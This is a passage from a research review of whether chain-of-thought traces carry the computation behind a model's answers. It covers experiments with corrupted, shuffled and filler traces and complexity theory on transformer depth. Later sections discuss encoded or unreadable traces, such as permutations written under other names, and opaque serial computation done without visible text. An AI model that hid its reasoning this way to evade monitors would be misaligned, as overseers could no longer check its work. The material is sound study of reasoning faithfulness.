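*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tried the same swap on iGSM, a synthetic set of school maths problems. Two of the researchers had also worked on the maze study. One problem is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea, the number of manatees in the marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23. The trace defines one quantity at a time: 18 ilea, 21 manatees, 21 glands, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and finally 21 × 16 = 14 organs in the marsh, which is the answer.

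Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. A program checks whether each step uses quantities already defined in the trace, takes the inputs the problem prescribes and gets the arithmetic right. It also checks whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A model that always answers zero scores about 15%, because any product with a zero in it is zero.

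These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
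| First 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The 81.7% for swapped traces resembles the maze result mainly because most of the problems were short. The model trained on swapped traces solved almost every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On harder problems it did little better than always answering zero. The model trained without traces did better even within the training range, so the swapped traces were no help there either. The traces the model wrote had become formulaic. For one problem about fish bones and another about animals in a newt enclosure, it wrote nearly the same three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then answered both correctly.

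For the shuffled conditions, Puduppully and colleagues randomly reordered all the tokens in the first sentences of each trace and left the later sentences intact. Shuffling 10% of the sentences, which affected about 21% of the tokens, did not reduce accuracy, although no trace passed the checker. With 30% shuffled, the model still solved 74.9% of the fifteen-operation problems, three times as many as with no trace.

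The shuffled text apparently still carried intermediate results, though neither a person nor the checker could follow it. In one example, the model's jumbled opening contained the numbers 13 and 22, the correct values of two quantities in the problem, and its later sentences used both to reach the right answer. In another, the model took the wrong number from the jumble and got the answer wrong. The content explanation can account for this, as it can for encoded reasoning. When 75% or more of the text was shuffled, the models mostly failed to finish their output on the hardest problems, so those scores are weaker evidence of how much information the tokens carried.

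### Correct answers after invalid traces

Even the arithmetic model that trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid trace. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with fifteen operations, 7.5% with twenty and 31.6% with twenty-three. In a little over half of the invalid traces at twenty-three operations, the equations were right but a step used the wrong quantity, an error that a reader could find only by going back to the problem.

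Luck explains most of those cases. In 234 of the 384, the error left the value of the step unchanged, usually because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. The rest were mostly traces that the checker couldn't parse, including one that had a capital U instead of a lowercase one. None of the invalid traces behind correct answers contained an arithmetic error. We would expect these results if the model does use the numbers in its trace and some of its mistakes happen not to change the answer.

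Answers were also still more likely to be right when the trace was valid. The counts Puduppully and colleagues give for twenty-three operations imply that the answer was right after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones.

Correct answers were also less likely to have valid traces on longer maze problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes that needed traces in that range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct answers had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%.

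Reinforcement learning can further weaken the connection between valid traces and correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The accuracy of the random-walls model that had learned from correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, while the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of mazes with both a correct answer and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, so all of the improvement came from answers with invalid traces. But the Wilson model's traces stayed about 98% valid as its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, so rewarding only the answer doesn't always make traces worse. The models trained on swapped traces also improved, reaching 99.5% on Wilson mazes, without ever writing a valid trace.

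*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found the same mismatch between accuracy and reasoning quality in medical question answering. After a model trained on another model's reasoning, its accuracy rose, but the error rate in the steps where it proposed possible diagnoses also rose, from 31.1% to 61.8%. A faulty step might do no harm because a later one corrected it, or because it concerned an option the model would have rejected anyway.

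A trace can be valid and still give the wrong impression of how a model works. The arithmetic model normally calculated only the quantities it needed, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But in training, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity, the model sometimes kept calculating towards the last one. In an enlarged version of the test, it included unnecessary steps in 9.6% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 1.3% for the original questions.

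### Corrupted digits and disordered steps

Small models trained from scratch allow clean experiments, but they are very different from the models people use. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger pretrained model, on 4,618 long traces generated by the reasoning model QwQ. Its average accuracy on four sets of competition-style maths problems rose from 54.2% before training to 66.3% after training on correct traces.

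Training on traces with half of the digits replaced by random ones gave a score of 64.2%, and replacing 70% of the digits gave 62.0%. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers gave 63.1%. Removing every sentence with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think again" gave 63.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of individual steps has little effect.

Those losses look larger when compared with the gain from training, which was only about 12 points. Corrupting 70% of the digits removed 4.3 points, or about 35% of the gain, and wrong answers removed about a quarter of it. The measurements are also noisy. One of the four tests, the AIME 2024 competition, has only 30 questions, and removing 20% of the reasoning phrases appeared to do more harm than removing all of them.

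When Li and colleagues randomised every digit, accuracy fell to 2.7%, far below the untrained model's. Probability may explain why accuracy dropped so suddenly. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time in any position, because the random choice is sometimes right, while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that learns to predict the likeliest digit will still learn the correct one. Once all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely, so the model can't learn which is correct. A model trained on badly but not completely corrupted arithmetic could therefore still write mostly correct arithmetic, much as models in the prompting experiments wrote good reasoning after invalid demonstrations.

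Li and colleagues then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems, but left the final written solution intact.

| Change to the steps | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling all the steps removed most of the gain, and replacing them all left the model almost 10 points worse than before training. The traces were still long and full of reasoning phrases. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

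The paper, subtitled "Structure, not content, is what matters!", counts the order of the steps as structure. But order matters because later steps use the results of earlier ones, which is how a trace helps under the content explanation. The replaced steps are the closest thing in this study to the swapped maze traces, and here they did serious harm.

### Traces with wrong final answers

Several later studies followed up the finding about wrong answers. For one of these, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 maths problems, then trained other models on either the correct or the incorrect ones. Training on incorrect solutions preserved 94.7% of the gain on maths tests. They argue that such training mostly teaches habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and continuing a long derivation, and adds little factual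 knowledge.

The models did not seem to learn the errors. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on the problems whose wrong solutions it was trained on, compared with 23.3 points for a copy trained on correct solutions. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain only one mistake among dozens of correct steps, so these experiments provide little evidence about reasoning that is wrong throughout.

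Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) offer the same explanation, along with another, in *Shape of Thought*. They found that a stronger model's traces with wrong answers could be better training material than correct solutions written by people, and they think this is partly because text from a related model is closer to what the model being trained would write. Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, which the models could barely play before training. Three models scored 34–38% after training on correct traces, but only 16–21% on incorrect ones.

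Keeping traces with wrong answers in the training data can appear to help. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports 50.0% on AIME 2025 after training on 1,000 unfiltered traces and 43.3% after training on only the 421 with correct answers. However, the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and filtering had removed many long traces on hard problems.

### Why swapped traces worked on mazes and not on arithmetic

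Showing that swapped traces help requires comparing them with no trace. The small Wilson models scored 83.3% when trained on swapped traces and 10.0% when trained on solutions alone. The arithmetic models and Qwen3-8B did not do better with swapped traces than with no trace. Valmeekam and colleagues give no solutions-only result for the random-walls models, which produced the most striking scores for swapped traces, so we know only that swapped traces did better than correct ones in those models, not whether they helped at all.

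In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models to answer questions about a passage after writing a trace that names the type of question and quotes the relevant fact. For some models, they made both parts of the training traces wrong but kept the answers right. On CoTemp, a set of questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% when trained with incorrect traces and 52.9% with correct ones. It scored 60.3% when trained without traces, so the correct traces lowered its score more than the incorrect ones raised it.

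Training on traces, whether correct or incorrect, beat answer-only training by more than four points in only one of the study's seven combinations of model and dataset. On questions from the Bing search engine, Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.4% without traces, 20.3% with incorrect ones and 26.3% with correct ones. Where traces bring no gain, the experiment can't show what drives the gain. The incorrect traces also weren't reliably incorrect, since the two small models trained on them still quoted the right fact for 57% and 74% of the CoTemp questions. The study is better evidence that models can answer correctly even when their traces are wrong. On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, models trained on correct traces answered 94.4% of questions correctly but identified the right facts in only 24.7%.

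The maze and arithmetic studies also tested different kinds of difficulty. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder arithmetic problems needed more steps, each depending on earlier ones. A model can do only a few such steps internally, and a trace about something unrelated gives it nowhere to write intermediate results. The maze study tested longer problems only on the model trained on correct traces, and nobody has shown that swapped traces help with longer problems.

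The form of the answer may also matter, since a maze solution is a list of moves while an iGSM answer is a single number. Each move becomes input for the next forward pass, so a model with a useless trace can still work through the maze step by step as it writes the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small model trained only on solutions had the same opportunity and solved just 10% of Wilson mazes.

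The swapped maze traces may have helped during training. A log from the wrong maze still shows which cells are next to each other and how distances add up, so learning to predict such logs might make the task itself easier to learn. The traces may also have helped at answer time, by giving the model thousands of extra positions in which to compute. Qwen3-8B's high score with no traces is weak evidence that the small models' main difficulty was learning the task, although Qwen3-8B is also far larger and may have seen mazes before. Neither study reports a direct test, which would be to make a model trained on swapped traces answer without writing one. If its accuracy held up, the benefit would have come from training, and if it collapsed, the model would need either the extra positions or the familiar format.

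## What theory says extra tokens can and cannot compute

Whether the extra positions alone could have helped the maze models depends on what a transformer can compute there. Theorists study this by treating the model as a circuit and asking which problems it could solve with the best possible parameters. Their proofs can show that no model of a given kind can perform a particular computation. A proof that suitable parameters exist is weaker evidence about real models, because training may never find them.

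### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of bits into an output. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth measures how many serial steps the computation needs.

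A forward pass has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed and each layer does the same short sequence of multiplications, sums and simple functions at every position. A longer input adds positions, which makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Attention is the only difficulty, because it has to add up contributions from all the earlier positions. A circuit can do this without getting deeper if it also has majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 and so can be used for counting.

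TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when their depth stays constant as the input length n grows and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. The smaller class AC0 has the same limits but no majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that one forward pass stays within TC0 if the model stores each number with about log n bits, just enough precision to count positions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that the limit drops to AC0 if the model stores each number with a constant number of bits.

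Some problems that people solve step by step are in TC0. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. A person would go through the string bit by bit and keep track, but a circuit can use one layer of n gates, where gate j outputs 1 if at least j of the bits are 1. If three of five bits are 1, the gates output 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the alternating sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 means "odd". With four 1s, the sum would be 0. AC0 circuits, which cannot count, provably fail at parity on long inputs.

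### What written tokens add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out any circuit of T gates if it writes about T tokens before its answer. Each token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from the question or from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network applies AND, OR or NOT. For example, suppose the circuit computes (NOT x) AND y, with x = 0 and y = 1. The model writes 1 for NOT x, then reads that 1 together with y and writes 1 for the AND. The circuit can have any depth because each computed value re-enters the bottom layer as an ordinary token, no matter how many steps it took to compute.

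With a trace of only about log n tokens, a constant-precision transformer still can't compute anything outside AC0, because a circuit could check every possible trace in parallel and keep the one that is consistent at every step. If each token has two possible values, ten tokens allow 1,024 traces. A thousand tokens allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is far too many to check this way.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what different lengths allow for transformers with logarithmic precision:

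| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every regular language, and nothing that needs more memory than about n |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading the input once, such as whether a series of moves brings a piece back to its starting square on a small board. The model can check such a pattern by writing the machine's state after each symbol. The positive results in the table assume an idealised form of attention, a mask that stops a position from attending to itself, and a slightly generalised normalisation step. The upper limits hold without these assumptions.

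Li and colleagues cite the experiments with wrong demonstrations as a sign that the form of a chain of thought matters at least as much as its content, and propose serial computation as the reason. But their construction depends on content, because each token must be the correct output of its gate. If one is wrong, every later gate that uses it receives a wrong value.

They also say their theory explains why a row of dots did not help LaMDA with school maths problems. The theory can only be part of the explanation, because the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, while most of those problems need only a few steps.

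Their experiments are more informative. They trained small transformers to compose a sequence of permutations of five objects, which they expected to require serial steps. Some models wrote the running result after each permutation. Others were trained to predict the same running results but could not read them back as input. Only the models that wrote the results did well, while the others mostly scored about 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. On addition modulo 7, which a circuit can do in parallel, models with few layers did well at moderate lengths without reading anything back. Since both groups trained on the same intermediate results, the benefit on permutations must have come largely from feeding those results into later passes.

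### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens give the circuit more gates in each layer but no more layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) works out how much this adds to what the model can compute. In its construction, each pause token stands for one gate or one wire of the circuit being simulated. The position encodings, which mark each token's position, also record which gates connect to which. One transformer layer copies values along the wires and the next computes the gates, so two layers of the model simulate one layer of the circuit.

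London and Kanade proved that transformers with polynomially many pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision, and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. Both results assume that the hidden state grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. They also proved that constant-precision models without pause tokens can solve only some of the problems in AC0, because a model with only n positions can't simulate circuits above a certain size. The cleanest version of this proof allows a separately designed model for each input length. They could not prove the same for logarithmic precision, because nobody knows how to show that problems in TC0 require very large circuits.

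Merrill and Sabharwal's *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* reaches TC0 by a different route, using a single set of parameters for all input lengths and an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Padded transformers were already known to compute nothing beyond TC0, and the paper shows that these models can compute all of it. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose number of padding tokens is polynomial in the input length. It shows that once each position has enough bits to be uniquely identified, the type of attention and the model's width don't affect what the model can compute, though numerical precision and depth still do. Repeating a block of layers more times as the input grows lets the model solve problems that need deeper circuits.

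For an input of 1,000 tokens, "polynomially many" filler tokens could mean a million (n²) or a billion (n³), so these theorems don't show that a few dozen dots would help much. They also imply that if a problem lies outside TC0, no polynomial amount of filler will let a transformer of fixed depth solve it at every input length, though a trace of n tokens may be enough.

London and Kanade also tested whether small models could learn to use the additional positions. They trained two-layer transformers on parity, which is in TC0. Ordinary models without pause tokens fell to chance accuracy by 100 bits of input. Models with one pause token per bit did much better. They even beat models without pause tokens that could attend in both directions, which were nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. But none of the models beat chance at any length without training targets for the intermediate results.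 The pause tokens were trained to predict the parallel threshold values described above, while the ordinary models were trained to predict the running parity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra positions. London and Kanade note that training data for reasoning usually contain serial steps, which give a model little help in learning to compute in parallel.

### The ceiling of a task and three theorems

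Most of these results are about whether a suitable transformer exists. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, instead ask how well any given transformer can do, however it was trained, once it loses the content of its trace. Let x be a random input of length n and y(x) its correct answer. The ceiling of the task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach:

ceiling = max over C of Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

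Here C ranges over circuits of TC0 gates that have depth at most d and size at most nˢ and may use random bits. d and s must stay fixed as n grows. Otherwise, a huge circuit could store the answer to every input of a given length, and the ceiling would always be 1.

He and colleagues call a task average-case serial if its ceiling stays clearly below 1 on long inputs, and maximally serial if a shallow circuit can do no better than guess. They prove three theorems, which they call necessity, depth and locality.

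The necessity theorem is about replacing the trace with something that does not depend on its content, such as dots, random tokens or a repeat of the question. The model's accuracy then can't exceed the ceiling:

accuracy with the trace replaced ≤ ceiling

The proof combines two circuits whose depths, d₁ and d₂, don't grow with the input. The first produces the replacement directly from the question. The second is the model's single forward pass, which reads the question and the replacement and produces the answer. Together they form a circuit of depth d₁ + d₂, which is also constant. The original trace may have taken thousands of passes to write, but the answer doesn't depend on it. The same argument covers any procedure that runs the model a constant number of times.

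The depth theorem is about imitating the trace. Suppose a shallow circuit tries to write traces like the model's own. Let η be the average distance between the two distributions of traces, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means that no trace could come from both. Then

η ≥ accuracy with the model's own trace − ceiling

Replacing the real traces with the imitations could lower accuracy by at most η, and by the necessity theorem the resulting accuracy could not exceed the ceiling. So if a model has 90% accuracy on a task whose ceiling is 1/60, any shallow imitation of its traces must have an error η of at least 0.88. At least some tokens in a successful trace must therefore build on earlier ones over a number of rounds that grows with the input. Other parts of the trace can be padding, because sentences that a shallow circuit could fill in from the rest don't affect the bound.

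According to the locality theorem, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished trace at least as accurately as the model does, because the model itself produces the answer in one pass after the trace ends. All the serial work must therefore have happened while the model was writing the trace.

These theorems assume a short answer. If the answer grows with the input, each answer token adds another forward pass, and He et al. count those tokens as part of the trace. The maze models were therefore not limited to one forward pass, because their answers were lists of moves.

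### Adding numbers and multiplying permutations

He and colleagues needed tasks with known computational limits, so they took them from group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. In the word problem, the model receives n random elements and has to combine them in order. They compared groups that give the model similar-looking inputs but differ in how much of the work a circuit can do in parallel.

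The simplest case is addition modulo 60, whose 60 elements are the numbers from 0 to 59. To add 17, 45, 52, 8 and 31, a person might write the running totals 17, 2, 54, 2 and 33. But the order doesn't matter, so a circuit can find the ordinary sum, 153, and take the remainder after dividing by 60, which is 33. TC0 circuits can add n numbers and divide at constant depth, so the ceiling is 1.

The group A5 also has 60 elements, which are the even permutations of five objects (the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce). Let p move the objects in positions 1, 2 and 3 one place to the right, with the third moving to position 1, and let q do the same for positions 3, 4 and 5. Applying p and then q turns ABCDE into CABDE and then CAEBD. Applying q and then p turns ABCDE into ABECD and then EABCD. The result depends on the order of the permutations, so knowing how often each one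 occurs is not enough to find it.

A problem can depend on order without being serial. Some groups in which order matters, called solvable groups, break down into layers in which it doesn't, and a TC0 circuit can deal with these layers one after another. A5 does not break down in this way. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that its word problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. If a TC0 circuit could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think they are different, but nobody has proved it.

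"Serial" here means that the depth needed to solve the problem keeps growing with the input, which is weaker than the everyday sense of one step per element. A circuit can multiply 128 permutations in only seven rounds by multiplying neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. Writing the running product after each element is another way to get enough depth.

To show that the ceiling on A5 is as low as guessing, He and colleagues also had to rule out circuits that succeed on many inputs but not all. They randomize any sequence g₁, …, gₙ by picking random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replacing each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes h. Neighbouring h's cancel in the product, so undoing h₀ and hₙ at the two ends recovers the original answer. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, another shallow circuit could solve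 any sequence by running the first on many randomized copies in parallel. That would contradict a slightly stronger form of the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. For random sequences in A5, the ceiling is therefore 1/60 plus a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

For S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, a circuit can rule out half of the possible answers by counting the odd permutations in the sequence, which shows whether the product is odd or even. Its accuracy is then at most 1/60, twice the rate for guessing.

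### Small models with and without their traces

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on these tasks. Some models learned to write every running product before answering. Others learned to answer in one pass, with the running products as training targets at every position so that they had plenty of information to learn from. These are the results for sequences of 128 elements, where A4 × Z5 is a solvable group in which order matters:

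| Group | Guessing rate | Ceiling | Trained without a trace | Trained with a trace | Same model, trace erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1/60 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/4 | about 1 | about 1/60 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1 | about 1/120 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1 | about 1/60 |

On A5, models with a trace had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the trace with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about what guessing would give (1/60, or 0.0167). After reinforcement learning on sequences of 32 elements that rewarded only the final answer, models scored between 0.709 and 0.804 with their traces but still only between 0.014 and 0.019 without them.

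But erasing the trace also reduced accuracy to the guessing rate on addition modulo 60, where the ceiling is 1. The theorem sets only an upper limit on accuracy, so it doesn't predict how far a model will fall when the ceiling is high. Models that had learned to rely on written totals had no other method ready. The erasure results show that all these models used their traces. The difference between parallel and serial tasks appears only in the models trained without traces, which solved addition modulo 60 but did no better than guessing on A5.

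On A4 × Z5, the models learned the part of the product that they could find by counting, which left four possible answers, and guessed among them. A shallow circuit can compute the rest, but training did not find it. He et al. also trained models with a fixed filler token in place of each running product and only the final answer as a target. These models learned nothing useful about any of the four groups, not even how to add eight numbers modulo 60, so their results don't test the theory.

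Models without a trace tracked the running product on A5 for longer when they had more layers: about 8 elements with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. The limit the theory predicts does exist, but eight layers are enough to combine dozens of permutations without a written trace.

Another experiment varied the length of the trace by having four-layer models write only every second running product, every fourth, and so on. These models all stayed at the guessing rate, and only a full trace gave an accuracy of 1.000. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a trace must grow with the input. But a trace with every second product also grows with the input, and it still failed. Each of its steps only has to combine two new elements with the last product, and four-layer models without a trace managed about 30 elements in one pass, so the failure is more likely a training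 problem than a limit on what a four-layer model can compute.

He and colleagues also showed that a drop in accuracy can be misleading when an experimenter scrambles a trace instead of erasing it. They built two models that write identical traces, in which the correct answer appears more often than any other element. Randomly shuffling the tokens leaves the answer equally easy to find in both traces. After the shuffle, the model that picks the most common element still had an accuracy of 1.000, while the other model, which outputs a fixed element whenever the trace is out of order, fell to about 1/60.

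### How far the theorems apply to real models

All these limits are asymptotic. They show that a model of fixed depth must eventually fail as inputs get longer, but not at what length. Large models have many more layers than the ones He and colleagues trained, and more than enough for a two-step sum like the bakery problem.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated actual numbers for Google's Gemma 3 models. They counted the basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, on the longest path through a model between one written token and the next. For the 27-billion-parameter version, their upper bound is

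11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the sequence, whether with filler or anything else, raises the bound by only 20 operations, or less than 0.2%. The bound does not tell us how many steps of reasoning the model can do in one pass, since a single step might take many basic operations and the model might not use most of the path.

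*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure of how much serial work a model can do without writing anything people can read. Across models with public parameters, this measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

Many of the limits also depend on unproved assumptions. The A5 result and the claim that models without traces can't recognise every regular language both assume that TC0 differs from NC1. The claim that polynomially long traces add power to models of logarithmic precision assumes that TC0 differs from P. The corresponding result for parity at constant precision needs no such assumption, because mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can do hardly better than guess. But that model of precision may be too strict at practical lengths. He and colleagues' small transformers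 reached at least 99.7% accuracy on parity without a trace in 15 of 18 training runs.

Nobody knows the ceiling for most tasks that people give to language models, such as fixing a program or answering a legal question, or for the competition maths on which He and colleagues tested open reasoning models. The ceiling also depends on which inputs come up. If nearly all the sequences in the A5 task contained at most three permutations that move anything, a shallow circuit could pick those out and look up their product. The ceiling would then be close to 1, even though the rare hard cases would still be beyond any shallow circuit. A subject can therefore include problems that need long serial reasoning even if most questions people ask about it do not.

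Even where a trace must carry information, it doesn't have to be readable or faithful. In the A5 task, a model could consistently write each permutation under another one's name, and a later pass could decode it just as well. The trace would look wrong to anyone who checked it, but it would still contain every running product. The information doesn't have to be text, either. Some experimental models feed a hidden state back into the bottom layer instead of a token, and He and colleagues show that the necessity and depth theorems also apply to a series of such states. If the number of these steps grows with the input, a model can do serial work without writing anything.

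## Small models trained to use filler and pause tokens

In theory, extra positions let a transformer do more computation in parallel even if the tokens there mean nothing. To test whether models can learn to do this, Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to solve number puzzles with rows of dots in place of a reasoning trace. The models succeeded, but only after they had also trained on a particular kind of written trace. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had already trained larger models on ordinary text with a special pause token. Those models improved on most benchmarks but gained little on maths.

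### Three numbers that sum to zero

In the main puzzle, 3SUM, the model sees a list of items, each a few digits long, and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit place, counting only the last digit of each sum (arithmetic modulo 10). For example, if the items are A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the answer is "true" because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the second digits to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, and both sums end in zero.

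One way to find this is to add up every pair and look for the item that would complete it:

| Pair | Sum | Item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A, C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A, D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B, C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| B, D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C, D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

No row needs the result of another row, so the model could do all the work in parallel across six dots. At each dot, one layer would fetch two items and add them, and the next would look for the missing third. The answer position would only have to check whether any dot had a match.

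In the other puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs that sum to zero. A single forward pass can do that easily, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the items by shifting their digits, and put the key showing which of ten sets of shifts they had used at the end of the input. The model can't use the key while processing the items that come before it, so it has to match them later. The filler in this puzzle alternates dots with repeats of the disguised items, so it isn't blank, but it adds no new information.

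### Accuracy with dots, traces and direct answers

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer version of Llama with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. Half of the examples had a written trace that went through the pairs in order, and the other half had dots instead. For comparison, they trained models to answer 3SUM directly, with five times as many passes through the data.

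With six items of three digits each, the models could learn 3SUM with or without dots. With twelve items, they reached 100% accuracy when they used dots or wrote out the trace. When they answered directly, accuracy was only 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. Making the items longer had a similar effect to adding more of them. Dots started to help at six digits per item in lists of eight, but three digits were enough in lists of ten.

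On 2SUM-Transform, the best of five runs scored 95.1% with a written trace, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with a direct answer. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%. Filler therefore provided about nine-tenths of the gain from a written trace:

(93.6 − 78.7) / (95.1 − 78.7) = 14.9 / 16.4 ≈ 91%

The poor direct answers don't prove that a model of this size needs dots to solve 3SUM. Pfau and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 items in one pass. They consider the estimate unrealistic because it ignores how hard such a solution would be to learn. Still, the dots may have made it easier to learn a solution that was already possible without them.

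### Why the models needed the right traces

When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, with lists of fourteen items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than with direct answers. The only feedback was whether the final "true" or "false" was right, which gave the models little guidance on what to compute at each of nearly two hundred dots. A written trace provides a target for every pair of items. The models trained on both traces and dots presumably learned to add pairs from the traces and then did the same at the dots. The parity models that London and Kanade trained also needed intermediate targets.

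For the dots to help, the traces also had to split into independent parts. Another experiment used traces more like a person's working, which added the first digits of three items and went on to the next digits only if the result was zero. Each step therefore depended on an earlier one, and a row of dots can't pass results from step to step. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these traces and dots did no better with dots than with direct answers. The ninth model scored over 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

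Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer can do computation at meaningless tokens and that its answer can depend on that computation, but not that ordinary chains of thought work this way. Most worked solutions in training data are serial, and models trained on serial traces did not learn to use dots. Equal accuracy with traces and dots also does not mean that a model ignores the sums it writes in a trace, since it could use written sums with a trace and hidden ones with dots.

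### Looking for the computation at the dots

To check that the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on fourteen items and 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 110 of them (60%). Fourteen items make 91 pairs, so this is roughly the number expected if each pair needed one dot. As a control, they repeated the test on puzzles easy enough to solve without dots. The retrained layer then needed no more than 2% of the dots, so the retraining itself does not create a need for them.

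Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined a similar model with the logit lens, which turns the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. At the dot positions, the first two layers favoured numbers from the puzzle and its intermediate steps. The dot became the top choice only in the later layers, where a number often ranked second.

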